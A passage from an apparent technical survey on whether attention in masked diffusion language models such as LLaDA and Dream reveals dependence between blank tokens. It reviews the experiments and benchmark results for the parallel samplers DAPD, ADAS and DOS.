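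Biologists want the graph in which all other positions are known because it helps them identify which positions are in contact. If position $a$ touches $b$ and $b$ touches $c$, then $a$ and $c$ may evolve together without touching, and a Potts model separates this indirect association from the direct ones. A sampler filling $a$ and $c$ while $b$ is blank has to account for the indirect association, so even a perfect map of couplings would not directly show which blanks to fill together.

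Full protein language models have many layers and ordinary attention, so the exact correspondence no longer applies, but attention in some of their heads still closely matches the folded structure. *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models* reports that in some of the best heads of ESM2-3B, up to 95.8% of the attention weights matched pairs in contact. *Paying attention to attention* found that, averaged over human proteins, attention correlated noticeably with contacts only in the 33rd and last layer of the model it examined. Neither result shows that pairs with little attention are independent, because nearly all of a head's large weights can fall on real contacts while many other contacts receive little attention.

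## How closely attention matches measured dependence

The protein models with the closest match had a single layer whose attention weights were the same for every input. Masked diffusion models have many layers, and their attention weights change with the text, so only experiments can show how well their attention matches dependence. Some researchers use artificial data whose dependencies they know. Others take real text, reveal one token, rerun the model and measure how much the predictions at other masked positions change.

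### Sequences with a known dependency graph

Kim and colleagues tested the attention scores that DAPD uses on their nine-token sequences of random digits and sums. They trained 30 eight-layer masked diffusion models and had them fill in sequences one token at a time in random orders. At each step, they averaged the attention between each pair of remaining blanks over both directions, all heads and the last two layers. They checked whether pairs with an edge in the true graph scored higher than pairs without one.

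They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-edge. It is 1 if every edge scores above every non-edge, and 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the graph. The average AUC was 0.928. When all nine tokens were blank, it was 0.923, which means that about 22 of the 288 possible pairings of the graph's 12 edges with its 24 non-edges were in the wrong order.

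Edges received 2.2 times as much attention as non-edges on average, but the attention on non-edges was still far from zero. If each position gave half of its attention to itself, a ratio of 2.2 would mean average scores of about 0.098 for edges and 0.045 for non-edges. A rule that accepts two tokens as independent only when the attention between them is negligible would hardly ever apply. A sampler instead has to set its threshold between two overlapping groups of positive scores, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose one that recovers the exact graph.

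The choice of layers made a large difference. The last column of the table concerns the number of edges at each blank, which DAPD estimates by adding up a blank's scores. It gives the share of pairs of blanks that this estimate puts in the wrong order:

| Layers averaged | AUC | Edge attention divided by non-edge attention | Pairs of blanks in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | 0.93 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
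| Last one | 0.92 | 2.16 | 0.06 |
| Last four | 0.90 | 2.06 | 0.08 |
| All eight | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.15 |
| First four | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.22 |
| First one | 0.73 | 1.62 | 0.37 |

Azangulov and colleagues' theory requires negligible attention in every layer, yet attention averaged over all layers identified the edges less well than attention from the last two layers. This result fits the theory poorly, but it does not quite test the theory's condition, which limits each layer separately rather than the average.

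The AUC also measures how well attention agrees with the graph, not with changes in predictions, and the two differ from the first step. All nine tokens are blank at that step, so every pair is independent and the measured influence in an accurate model would be zero for all 36 pairs. Attention still separates edges from non-edges, presumably because the models have learned attention patterns that become useful once some tokens are visible, and the same patterns appear when none are.

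This helps DAPD, since filling in two digits and their sum at once would usually produce an error. At later steps, the same scoring can reward a mistake, because low attention counts as correct even between the digits that determine one another without sharing an edge.

The graph in this experiment is also the same for every sequence, so a model can learn one fixed set of dependencies between positions. In ordinary text, these dependencies differ from sentence to sentence.

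### Equations, puzzles and programs

Yusuf Sahin and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaDA and Dream in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which introduces the ADAS sampler. They wrote sequences of equations in which three numbers determine a fourth as their sum, product, minimum or maximum, and replaced some of the numbers with blanks. In LLaDA's final layer, the average attention between two blanks was 0.0073 if they belonged to the same equation and 0.0019 if they did not. In Dream, the averages were 0.0095 and 0.0048.

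Average attention was higher between blanks in the same equation than between blanks in different equations, by a factor of 3.8 in LLaDA and 2.0 in Dream. But blanks in the same equation are also closer together, and nearby tokens tend to attend to each other anyway. Blanks in the same equation also don't always constrain each other. If the smallest of three numbers is 2 and one of them is visibly 2, the other two can be any numbers from 2 upwards, independently of each other. Most importantly, blanks that usually do depend on each other received less than 1% of a position's attention on average, so a weight that looks negligible may belong to a dependent pair.

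In a simpler version with only sums and products, Sahin and colleagues blanked two numbers and had Dream fill both in one pass. Dream succeeded in 71% of cases when the blanks were in different equations and in 30% when they were in the same equation. This confirms that the dependence matters for parallel filling, but the experiment did not measure attention.

*Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Berrayana, Malon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the predictions themselves follow known dependencies. In a 4×4 Sudoku, the rules link each cell to the seven others in its row, column or block. When the correct digits in those seven cells were revealed, LLaDA predicted the target cell wrongly 1.0% of the time and Dream never did. When seven unlinked cells were revealed instead, the error rates were 60.2% and 19.6%. Changes in predictions are therefore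 a sensible standard for judging attention, at least where the model has learned the rules.

Wu and Goodman (2022) made an early attempt to read dependence from attention in *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*. They trained a masked model to infer hidden values in short probabilistic programs, which are programs that draw random values. For three programs, they plotted the last layer's attention from the hidden value to each line of code. When two pairs of variables were independent of each other, the model mostly attended within the correct pair. In a program with two possible causes of one effect, the attention pattern changed with which values were visible, as it should.

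These plots are suggestive, but Wu and Goodman did not measure how well they matched the true graphs. The code also states which variable each line uses, so the model could find the right lines from the variable names alone, whereas ordinary prose seldom states dependencies so explicitly.

Attention does not always resemble the structure of the data. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) applied a threshold to the attention weights of networks that take a graph as input, and compared the resulting graph with the input graph. The F1 score, which reaches 100% only if all edges match, was below 4% on every dataset for models that could distribute attention freely, and between 28% and 86% for models with a built-in bias towards connected nodes. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because an edge in an input graph is not necessarily a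 statistical dependence, but it is a reason to test each type of model separately.

### How rare near-zero attention is

To choose DAPD's starting thresholds, Kim and colleagues recorded the scores between blanks while LLaDA and Dream wrote 256-token answers one token at a time. Almost no pairs scored below 0.01 in LLaDA or 0.005 in Dream.

This is surprising, because each prompt contained five unrelated trivia questions. If the answers were equally long, about 80% of pairs of blanks would belong to different answers. Blanks in different answers should be almost independent, apart from where each answer begins. A sampler that required near-zero scores would therefore miss most of the independent pairs.

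The scores in this measurement are normalised, so 0.01 does not mean 1% of a position's attention. Raw weights could not produce the measured result, because each position's weights sum to 1, so at most about 39% of the pairs among 256 blanks can have an average weight of 0.01 or more. Sahin and colleagues, who ran DAPD for comparison, describe its score as normalised by the maximum, which would make 0.01 equal to 1% of the strongest link.

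Raw attention weights look sparse. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) averaged the weights across heads in Dream's final layer while the model solved mathematics problems. Most tokens attended mainly to themselves and their immediate neighbours, and a few key tokens received attention from many positions. Each token also attended to largely the same tokens throughout generation.

That constancy is a problem for using attention to measure conditional independence, because whether two tokens are conditionally independent can change as the sampler reveals others. In the earlier example, a capital and a currency depend on each other only until the country is known. If the attention between their blanks stays the same when the sampler fills in the country, it cannot reflect that change. However, the constancy was observed in attention maps from one model, and these maps may not show small shifts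 between particular blanks.

### Revealing one token in real text

The most informative experiment on real text is also by Sahin and colleagues. They had LLaDA and Dream solve 100 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500, and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. At each step, the sampler filled the eight blanks whose predictions had the highest confidence. The researchers examined five steps in the generation of each answer, including the first and the last.

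At each point, they took the blank, out of eight, where the model's prediction was most confident and recorded how much attention each of the other seven gave it, averaged over the heads of the final layer. They then revealed only that token in a copy of the text, reran the model and calculated the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at the other seven. This gave 3,500 pairs for each model and benchmark.

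They compared attention with the measured change using Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, one ranks the pairs once by attention and once by change. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs, then without ties the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It depends only on order, so a high value does not require the change to be proportional to the attention.

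The table gives the correlation in three forms. The first compares only the seven blanks at a single point in an answer, and averages the results over 500 such points. The other two rank all 3,500 pairs together, using either the raw attention weight or the weight multiplied by $1-c$, where $c$ is the probability of the revealed token before it was revealed.

| Benchmark | Model | Raw attention, same point | Raw attention, all pairs | Attention × uncertainty, all pairs |
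|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Dream | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | LLaDA | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| MATH500 | Dream | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| MATH500 | LLaDA | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| HumanEval | Dream | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| HumanEval | LLaDA | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| MBPP | Dream | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| MBPP | LLaDA | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Raw attention contains information about influence in all eight cases. The lowest correlation, 0.20, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.25. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they treat the 500 points as separate observations, although each answer supplied five of them. For comparison, the model's confidence at a blank had a correlation between −0.11 and 0.12 with the change at that blank, so it gave almost no indication of which of the seven predictions would change.

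The correlations are still modest, and distance may explain part of them. Neighbouring blanks attend to each other and tend to influence each other, so ranking by distance alone might do fairly well. Sahin and colleagues note that attention may reflect syntax, position or formatting. Their test covers only the final layer and the blanks that a confidence-based sampler would fill next.

In 1,098 of the points, penalizing blanks for their attention to the revealed token changed which blank the sampler would fill second. After the first token was revealed, the prediction for the postponed blank changed by an average KL divergence of 0.79, compared with 0.23 for the blank that replaced it. The difference had the same sign in seven of the eight cases and was close to zero for Dream on MBPP. Attention thus helped to pick the safer blank, but even an average of 0.23 is larger than the divergence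 produced by a shift from 50/50 to 75/25. A few large changes may account for much of that average.

*DAWN* (2026), which presents another attention-based sampler, reports a related comparison. The sampler removes positions that act as attention sinks, then links two blanks if the attention from one to the other exceeds a threshold. The median change in the prediction at one blank after filling the other was much larger for linked pairs than for unlinked pairs. The gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups in the distance between blanks or in how uncertain the model was about the blank that was filled.

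### Why nearly certain tokens have little influence

Multiplying attention by uncertainty raised the correlation to about 0.8 because revealing a token that the model already expects provides little new information. Information theory makes this precise through entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. If one word has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

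The mutual information of two blanks is the average KL divergence of the new prediction at one from the old, taken over the words that could appear at the other. Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, calculate it as a reduction in entropy:

$$I(X_i; X_j) = H(X_i) - H(X_i \mid X_j)$$

Here $H(X_i \mid X_j)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about $X_i$ once $X_j$ is known. It cannot be negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed $H(X_i)$. Because mutual information is symmetric, it cannot exceed $H(X_j)$ either. Revealing a blank with an entropy of 0.08 bits therefore gives at most 0.08 bits about any other blank on average, regardless of the attention weights between them.

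The bound concerns an average over all the words that could appear, but Sahin and colleagues revealed only the most probable one. A similar argument covers this case. If the model's predictions fit a joint distribution, the old prediction at $j$ is a mixture of the prediction after the expected word and the prediction after any other word:

$$p_{\text{old}} = c\,p_{\text{new}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{other}}$$

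Subtracting $p_{\text{new}}$ from both sides shows that the total variation distance between the old and new predictions is at most $1-c$. If the revealed word had a probability of 0.99, no word's probability at $j$ can change by more than one percentage point, even if the attention weight is 0.9. If the revealed word had a probability of 0.6, the limit is 40 percentage points. The KL divergence, in the order that Sahin and colleagues use, has no such fixed limit, and a model with inconsistent predictions can exceed the limit on total variation. Large changes should still be rarer after a nearly certain word.

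The correlation of 0.8 reflects the revealed token's uncertainty as well as attention. At any one point, all seven blanks share the same revealed token, so multiplying by its uncertainty doesn't change their order. The improvement comes entirely from comparing points across texts, because the revealed token is nearly certain at some points and doubtful at others. Uncertainty alone might produce much of this improvement, but Sahin and colleagues don't report the correlation for uncertainty without attention. The separate contribution of attention is therefore clearest in the correlations within a single point, which range from 0.20 to 0.44.

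They also derive the product of attention and uncertainty by treating the network as approximately linear around the current text. The derivation assumes that the squared sensitivity of one prediction to another token is proportional to the attention weight. The experiment is meant to test nearly the same relation, so the derivation explains the design of the sampler but adds no evidence that attention measures influence.

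Measuring dependence exactly would mean trying every possible token at every blank, which takes $1 + NV$ runs of the model for $N$ positions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. That is 730 runs for a standard Sudoku, with 81 cells and nine digits, and about 25.6 million for 256 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Experiments on language therefore try only one token at each blank, so they may miss dependence that another token would have exposed. Wang, Sharma and Li used exact values for Sudoku to train a small network that estimates mutual information from the model's internal vectors, without relying on its attention weights.

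### Evidence from tokens that had already passed a test

Azangulov and colleagues support their argument from zero attention with their own measurements, but the way they chose tokens makes the results hard to interpret. They ran PUNT on conversational prompts with four limits on KL divergence. Their plot of last-layer attention against KL divergence, described earlier, includes only tokens that PUNT accepted. So does a second plot, which shows how much the layer's output changed when the researchers filled in the tokens accepted before each one.

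A counterexample to their argument would be a blank that has low attention weights on the other tokens but whose prediction changes a lot when those tokens are filled in. PUNT rejects blanks whose predictions change a lot, whatever their attention, so the plots would omit most counterexamples. Testing whether low attention implies a small change would require including the rejected tokens. The accepted tokens can still show how often a large attention weight goes with a small change, which is relevant to the claim that a prediction stays unchanged *only if* attention is negligible. The researchers also report no correlation or error rate.

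Azangulov and colleagues also made a more useful measurement, which does not involve attention. PUNT relies on independence stability so that the tokens it finally accepts barely change one another's predictions. They checked this directly in LLaDA answers of 1,024 tokens. The divergence at accepted tokens stayed below the permitted limit, regardless of how many tokens PUNT had already accepted in the same step. This is evidence that the sampler works in practice, even if the attention-based explanation is wrong.

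### Why a correlation cannot certify a pair

An AUC or a rank correlation describes a whole collection of pairs, but a sampler has to decide about particular ones. Suppose that seven blanks have the following ranks, where 1 is the highest:

| Blank | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by attention to the revealed token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rank by change in prediction | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

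The squared differences add up to 36, which gives a correlation of 0.36, the same as on GSM8K. But blank G has the lowest attention weight on the revealed token and the third-largest change, so it would have been a poor choice for a sampler to fill G first because of its low attention.

Higher correlations don't rule out the same mistake. Suppose that, out of 3,500 pairs, the 105 with the lowest attention have the 105 largest changes, and the remaining pairs are ranked in perfect order. The correlation is still 0.83. Real data are unlikely to look like this, but the example shows that a high overall correlation can occur despite large errors among the lowest weights, which a sampler would treat as evidence of independence. Similarly, an AUC of 0.92 in the nine-token test is compatible with one edge scoring below 22 of the 24 non-edges, as long as the other eleven edges score above all 24.

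Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes. If every prediction changed ten times as much, the correlation would stay the same, even though filling the blanks together would be far riskier. Judging that risk requires knowing how often a pair below the sampler's attention threshold has a change larger than the sampler can tolerate. *DAWN* comes closer to measuring this by reporting a separate median for unlinked pairs, but the ranges shown with its medians end at the 75th percentile, which leaves out the quarter of pairs with the largest changes.

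How much a prediction can change without affecting a sampler's output depends on how the sampler chooses words. Berrayana and colleagues define dependence as how far a prediction can move when the correct tokens at one or more other blanks are revealed. They prove that the most probable word stays the same if the gap between its probability and the second word's is large enough compared with this movement. If the prediction moves by 0.1 in total variation, the first word's probability can fall by at most 0.1 and the second's can rise by at most 0.1, so a gap of more than 0.2 is sufficient. For a sampler that always takes the most probable word, filling two blanks together can therefore be safe even if their tokens are dependent. Attention weights do not show the size of this gap.

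Tests of single pairs may also miss the joint effect of several tokens. Ringel and colleagues measured how often this happens in Dream, using 5,000 prompts with responses and random sets of up to six blanks. In fewer than 6% of cases, revealing the whole set changed a prediction by more than the sum of the changes from revealing each token alone. For small random sets, the sum of the pairwise changes is therefore usually at least as large as the joint change. However, samplers don't choose which blanks to fill together at random, and PUNT's groups can contain hundreds of tokens.

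## What happens when text generators rely on attention

A sampler can benefit from attention weights even if they prove nothing about independence. They only need to improve its ranking of which blanks to fill, and an occasional mistake reduces accuracy only a little. A guarantee of independence, however, has to hold for every pair it covers. Benchmark scores can show whether attention is a useful heuristic but not that it guarantees independence, because a sampler that fills two dependent blanks together may still pick words that fit.

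DAPD and ADAS use attention to decide which blanks to fill during the same pass. A third sampler, DOS, uses it to decide which blanks to fill first.

### DAPD: filling unconnected blanks together

In each pass, DAPD draws its graph by comparing the attention score of every pair of blanks with the threshold. It then adds up the scores at each blank, multiplies the total by the model's confidence there (the probability of the most likely word), and sorts the blanks from highest to lowest. In that order, it accepts each blank that has no edge to one already accepted. It fills the accepted blanks, runs the network again and draws a new graph.

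Suppose blank B has edges to A and C, D has no edges, and DAPD considers them in the order B, A, C, D. It accepts B, skips A and C, and accepts D. The next pass can fill A and C together if they still share no edge. Kim and colleagues took this procedure from graph colouring, which aims to use few colours while giving neighbouring nodes different ones. Each pass corresponds to a colour, and starting with the most connected blanks tends to reduce the number of passes. Once fewer than half of the blanks remain, DAPD also uses a confidence threshold of 0.9, so its speed does not come from attention alone.

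The clearest success is on the prompts with five unrelated trivia questions, where LLaDA had 256 positions for its answers:

| Sampler | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 256 | 52.6% |
| KLASS (requires confident predictions that have stopped changing) | 177 | 52.2% |
| EB-Sampler (limits the entropy of the group) | 131 | 51.2% |
| Fast-dLLM (requires high confidence) | 124 | 52.1% |
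| DAPD | 66 | 52.1% |

DAPD worked on all five answers at once, while the other samplers mostly filled neighbouring positions. These prompts suit DAPD because many of the blanks are independent by construction, but attention did help it find the independent ones.

On ordinary benchmarks, the comparison depends on how the other samplers are set up. The table gives LLaDA's accuracy in percent, with the number of passes in brackets. Fast-dLLM either completes the answer in four consecutive blocks or treats it as one block, with a rule that holds back end-of-sequence tokens:

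| Benchmark | DAPD | Fast-dLLM, four blocks | Fast-dLLM, one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 36.6 (45) | 37.2 (92) | 37.2 (108) |
| MBPP | 40.4 (38) | 20.6 (42) | 40.4 (153) |
| GSM8K | 71.7 (49) | 76.8 (73) | 68.5 (110) |
| MATH500 | 29.0 (59) | 28.0 (96) | 27.8 (133) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.0 (50) | 58.3 (100) | 64.7 (178) |

DAPD used the fewest passes on every benchmark. Its large lead in accuracy on MBPP disappears in the last column, so that lead came from the block setting, not from better choices of which blanks to fill. DAPD is still faster, in real time as well as in passes. On HumanEval, it produced 106 tokens per second, compared with 51 for Fast-dLLM and 20 for filling one token at a time.

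DAPD's results are weaker where tokens constrain one another closely. On the Latin squares and small Sudokus of *ParallelBench*, DAPD scored 27.3 and Fast-dLLM 29.6, though DAPD used slightly fewer passes (19 against 23). On tasks such as sorting or reversing a list of 15 names, the two scored about the same (55.3 and 55.9), but DAPD took 19 passes and Fast-dLLM took 10. DAPD did much better at building sentences from given words, scoring 88.2 against 78.2. With Dream, DAPD led on GSM8K but scored 42.1% on HumanEval, far below KLASS, which scored 59.8% and used 133 passes to DAPD's 112.

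### ADAS: a penalty instead of a prohibition

ADAS has no threshold for attention and forbids no pair. It begins with the blank where the model is most confident, then gives every other blank $i$ the score

$$u_i = c_i - 40 \sum_{s \in S} \alpha_{is}\,(1 - c_s)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence at $i$, $S$ is the set of blanks already chosen for this pass, and $\alpha_{is}$ is the attention from $i$ to $s$, averaged over the heads of the final layer. ADAS adds the blank with the highest score to $S$, updates the scores and repeats.

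Suppose the first blank has a confidence of 0.90. Blank A has a confidence of 0.88 and gives the first blank a weight of 0.05, so its score falls by 0.20 to 0.68. Blank B has a confidence of 0.80 and a weight of only 0.005, so its score falls only to 0.78 and it comes next. If the first blank's confidence were 0.99, the penalty for A would shrink to 0.02 and A would come next instead.

ADAS only changes the order in which a sampler considers blanks. The sampler's rule still determines when to stop adding them, so Sahin and colleagues could test the penalty with three existing samplers while keeping the number of passes the same. When the samplers filled at least four tokens per pass on average, ADAS raised accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 10.5 for Dream. It helped in 80 of 90 comparisons and hurt in the other 10.

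The averages hide a pattern that appears when the number of tokens per pass is fixed. These are LLaDA's scores in percent:

| Tokens per pass | HumanEval, confidence only | HumanEval, with ADAS | GSM8K, confidence only | GSM8K, with ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 42.5 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 21.9 |

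At eight tokens per pass, the penalty prevents much of the accuracy loss from parallel filling, but accuracy is still far below that of filling one token at a time. At two or four tokens per pass, the penalty lowers accuracy on GSM8K. Attention therefore helps in choosing among risky groups of tokens, but the tokens in the chosen groups are still far from independent.

Sahin and colleagues chose the penalty strength using LLaDA's HumanEval scores and used the same value everywhere. On that benchmark, at eight tokens per pass, their accuracy was 9.8% with attention from the first layer, 15.2% with a middle layer and 20.1% with the final layer. First-layer attention cannot reflect what the model predicts at a blank, so part of the gain may come from spacing the chosen blanks further apart. A penalty based on distance alone would test this, but the published ablations do not include one.

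Sahin and colleagues state that weak attention does not guarantee that two tokens are compatible, and that attention misses effects involving more than two tokens. ADAS can improve a ranking without such a guarantee, but it offers no protection when dependent blanks have little attention between them, because its penalty is then close to zero. Related samplers keep conflicting blanks apart in other ways. *DAWN* separates strongly linked blanks when the model is unsure of them, and *Cluster-Level Attention-Guided Parallel Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) marks conflicts between clusters of blanks.

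### DOS: filling the best-supported blanks first

The order in which a sampler fills in tokens matters even when it fills them one at a time. Berrayana and colleagues give the example of a word problem about three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each. A model that filled in the product before the numbers being multiplied wrote 49 instead of 49.50 and got the final total wrong. When the researchers made it fill in the numbers first, it got the total right.

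Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026), in *DOS*, proposed using attention to find blanks whose supporting tokens are already known. DOS averages the weights over the heads of one layer and gives each blank $m$ the score

$$\text{dep}(m) = \sum_{u \in \text{known}} \alpha_{mu}$$

DOS fills the blanks that have the highest scores. Because a position's weights sum to 1, the score equals 1 minus the attention that $m$ gives to all blanks, including itself. DOS therefore also treats low attention to blanks as a sign that their missing words don't matter.

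Zhou and colleagues reported large gains over confidence when the sampler could fill any position in the answer. The table compares these scores with those for blocks of 32 tokens, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Confidence, any position | Confidence, blocks of 32 | DOS, any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 31.7 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 21.4 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 27.4 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
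| Dream, GSM8K | 31.1 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| Dream, MATH500 | 13.6 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 28.7 | 58.5 | 59.2 |

Most of DOS's advantage over the confidence rule disappears once blocks force that rule to work roughly from left to right. This suggests that the advantage may have come from the order in which DOS filled in the text, whether or not attention had identified the right dependencies.

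### Why DOS writes from left to right

Berrayana and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by comparing DOS with plain left-to-right filling, which earlier work had not done. They reimplemented DOS, used no blocks, and filled one token per pass. Without the end-of-sequence fix described below, DOS with first-layer attention scored exactly the same as left-to-right filling on all seven tasks, for both LLaDA and Dream. The fix slightly changes two of the LLaDA scores and one of the Dream scores. The share of position pairs that this version of DOS filled right to left rounded to 0.00 on every task.

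The table gives the scores in percent. For Sudoku, they are the share of correct cells. Countdown asks the model to reach a target number by arithmetic:

| Task | LLaDA: DOS and left-to-right | LLaDA: confidence | LLaDA: confidence with fix | Dream: DOS and left-to-right | Dream: confidence | Dream: confidence with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 50.5 | 63.8 | 81.1 | 37.8 | 80.6 |
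| MATH500 | 37.0 | 19.2 | 27.2 | 41.6 | 7.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | 36.6 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 58.5 | 26.8 | 53.7 |
| MBPP | 37.8 | 22.6 | 39.0 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 56.8 |
| Trip planning | 6.7 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Sudoku | 21.7 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 49.4 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| Countdown | 32.4 | 45.4 | 36.3 | 45.3 | 53.5 | 54.7 |

Sudoku is the most informative case because a cell depends on its row, column and box, and reading order has no special role. A sampler that detected these dependencies should have departed from left-to-right order, but DOS did not, and it got far fewer cells right than the confidence rule.

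In the first layer, blanks differ only in their position, so differences in their attention come almost entirely from position. LLaDA and Dream encode position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between them. If attention falls with distance, the blank right after the known text gives that text the most attention.

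For example, suppose positions 1 to 3 are known, positions 4 to 6 are blank, and the attention weights, before being scaled to sum to 1, halve with each step of distance. Positions 4, 5 and 6 then give 33%, 18% and 11% of their attention to the known text, so DOS fills position 4 first. With position 4 known, those shares rise to 38% for position 5 and 24% for position 6, so DOS fills position 5 next.

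But attention does not have to fall with distance under RoPE. Berrayana and colleagues note that the known result concerns an upper bound on the scores. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proved that for any query and any distance, some key receives its largest weight at that distance. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that the scores combine sines and cosines of the distance, which rise and fall. The left-to-right order must therefore depend partly on these models' learned queries and keys, and measurements of that order are better evidence for it than the argument from RoPE.

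The argument also doesn't explain later layers, where the vectors at different blanks do differ. When DOS used attention from the last 30% of layers, it still filled blanks in nearly left-to-right order in LLaDA. In Dream it departed further from that order, but with the fix its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 77.9% on GSM8K and from 41.6% to 33.2% on MATH500. On Sudoku, the order remained almost left to right in both models.

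Berrayana and colleagues also ran DAPD at one token per pass, which tests only its preference for highly connected blanks. DAPD had the best LLaDA score on Countdown (47.4% without the fix), but on GSM8K with the fix it was only slightly better than confidence in LLaDA (65.1% against 63.8%) and clearly worse in Dream (73.7% against 80.6%). These results are evidence against using attention to choose the order in which to fill blanks. Because DAPD filled only one token per pass, they don't show how well attention separates conflicting blanks, which is what ADAS uses it for.

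### How end-of-sequence tokens distorted the comparison

Filling the most confident blanks first did badly in the original comparison largely because of end-of-sequence tokens. According to *Rainbow Padding* (2025), developers use these tokens to fill the space after short answers during instruction training, so the models learn to predict them far too readily near the end. A sampler that goes by confidence therefore writes them before it has written an answer. *VoidPadding* (2026) found that they also spread leftwards, because having some in place makes the model more likely to predict others. In one example, blocking attention to them stopped the spread and led to the correct answer.

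The developers of LLaDA proposed a fix that excludes any blank whose most likely token is end-of-sequence, unless that is the most likely token at every blank. It raised the confidence rule's score on GSM8K by 13 points for LLaDA and by 43 for Dream. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) similarly reports that suppressing these tokens raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.8% to 75.6% and reduced the share of responses that gave an answer without any reasoning from 90.8% to 3.2%.

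Left-to-right filling hardly needs the fix, since the model rarely predicts an end-of-sequence token for the next blank until the answer is complete. DOS had the same protection, so comparing it with an uncorrected confidence rule mostly measured which sampler avoided ending too early. With the fix, the confidence rule overtakes DOS on MBPP for LLaDA. A related rule, which fills the lowest-entropy blank first, also overtakes DOS on HumanEval for LLaDA (37.2%) and on GSM8K for Dream (82.6%). However, the fix lowers LLaDA's score on Countdown.

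Berrayana and colleagues also attribute the earlier results to shorter answers, but this explanation fits only HumanEval. On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, twice as many as Berrayana and colleagues, which left more room for end-of-sequence tokens.

### A dependency score without attention

Failing to find dependencies through attention does not make them unimportant, so Berrayana and colleagues defined a score that measures them directly. For a blank $v$, they reveal the correct token $x_u^*$ at another blank $u$, rerun the model and compute the KL divergence of the new prediction from the old. The Pre-Commit score is the largest such change over all the other blanks:

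$$\mu(v) = \max_{u \neq v} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(X_v \mid \text{visible text}, x_u^*) \,\|\, p(X_v \mid \text{visible text})\big)$$

They fill in the correct token because, when a model is confidently wrong about $u$, filling in its own prediction might only confirm the mistake.

The theorem compares this score with the margin $m(v)$, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at $v$. If

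$$m(v) > \sqrt{2\,\mu(v)}$$

then revealing the correct token at any one other blank leaves the most likely token at $v$ unchanged. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation distance between two predictions is at most $\sqrt{\mu/2}$ when the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. The margin can shrink by at most twice that distance, which is $\sqrt{2\mu}$.

If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is 0.3. A Pre-Commit score of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.2, so the top token is safe, but a score of 0.08 gives a limit of 0.4, and the theorem no longer guarantees this. The same reasoning applies when several tokens are revealed together, but it then requires the largest change over all sets of that size, which may be much larger than the change from any one token.

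The theorem guarantees that the choice of word stays the same, but it doesn't establish independence. A sampler can't use it directly, because computing the score requires the correct tokens. It does explain why filling whichever blank has the largest margin is often consistent with the dependencies between tokens, even though the rule doesn't measure them.

Berrayana and colleagues measured how often this happens by having Dream fill 100 Sudoku grids. The condition held for 63% of the tokens chosen by largest margin and 47% of those chosen by DOS, which again worked from left to right. At least one correct token would, by itself, have changed the top choice in 24% of cases under the margin rule and 41% under DOS. These unstable choices were correct only 7.5% of the time under the margin rule and 20.7% under DOS. About a quarter of the choices that met the condition were also wrong, either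 because the model would have needed several more tokens or because it did not know the answer.

### What confidence already reveals about dependence

A confidence rule looks at each blank separately, so it has no direct view of how two blanks are related. Four fair coins and four coins of which exactly two show heads look the same one coin at a time, yet the total correlation is 0 bits in the first case and 1.4 bits in the second. The separate predictions do set an upper limit, however. If $H_i$ is the entropy at blank $i$ and the model's predictions fit a joint distribution, then

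$$\text{total correlation} \;\le\; \sum_i H_i - \max_i H_i$$

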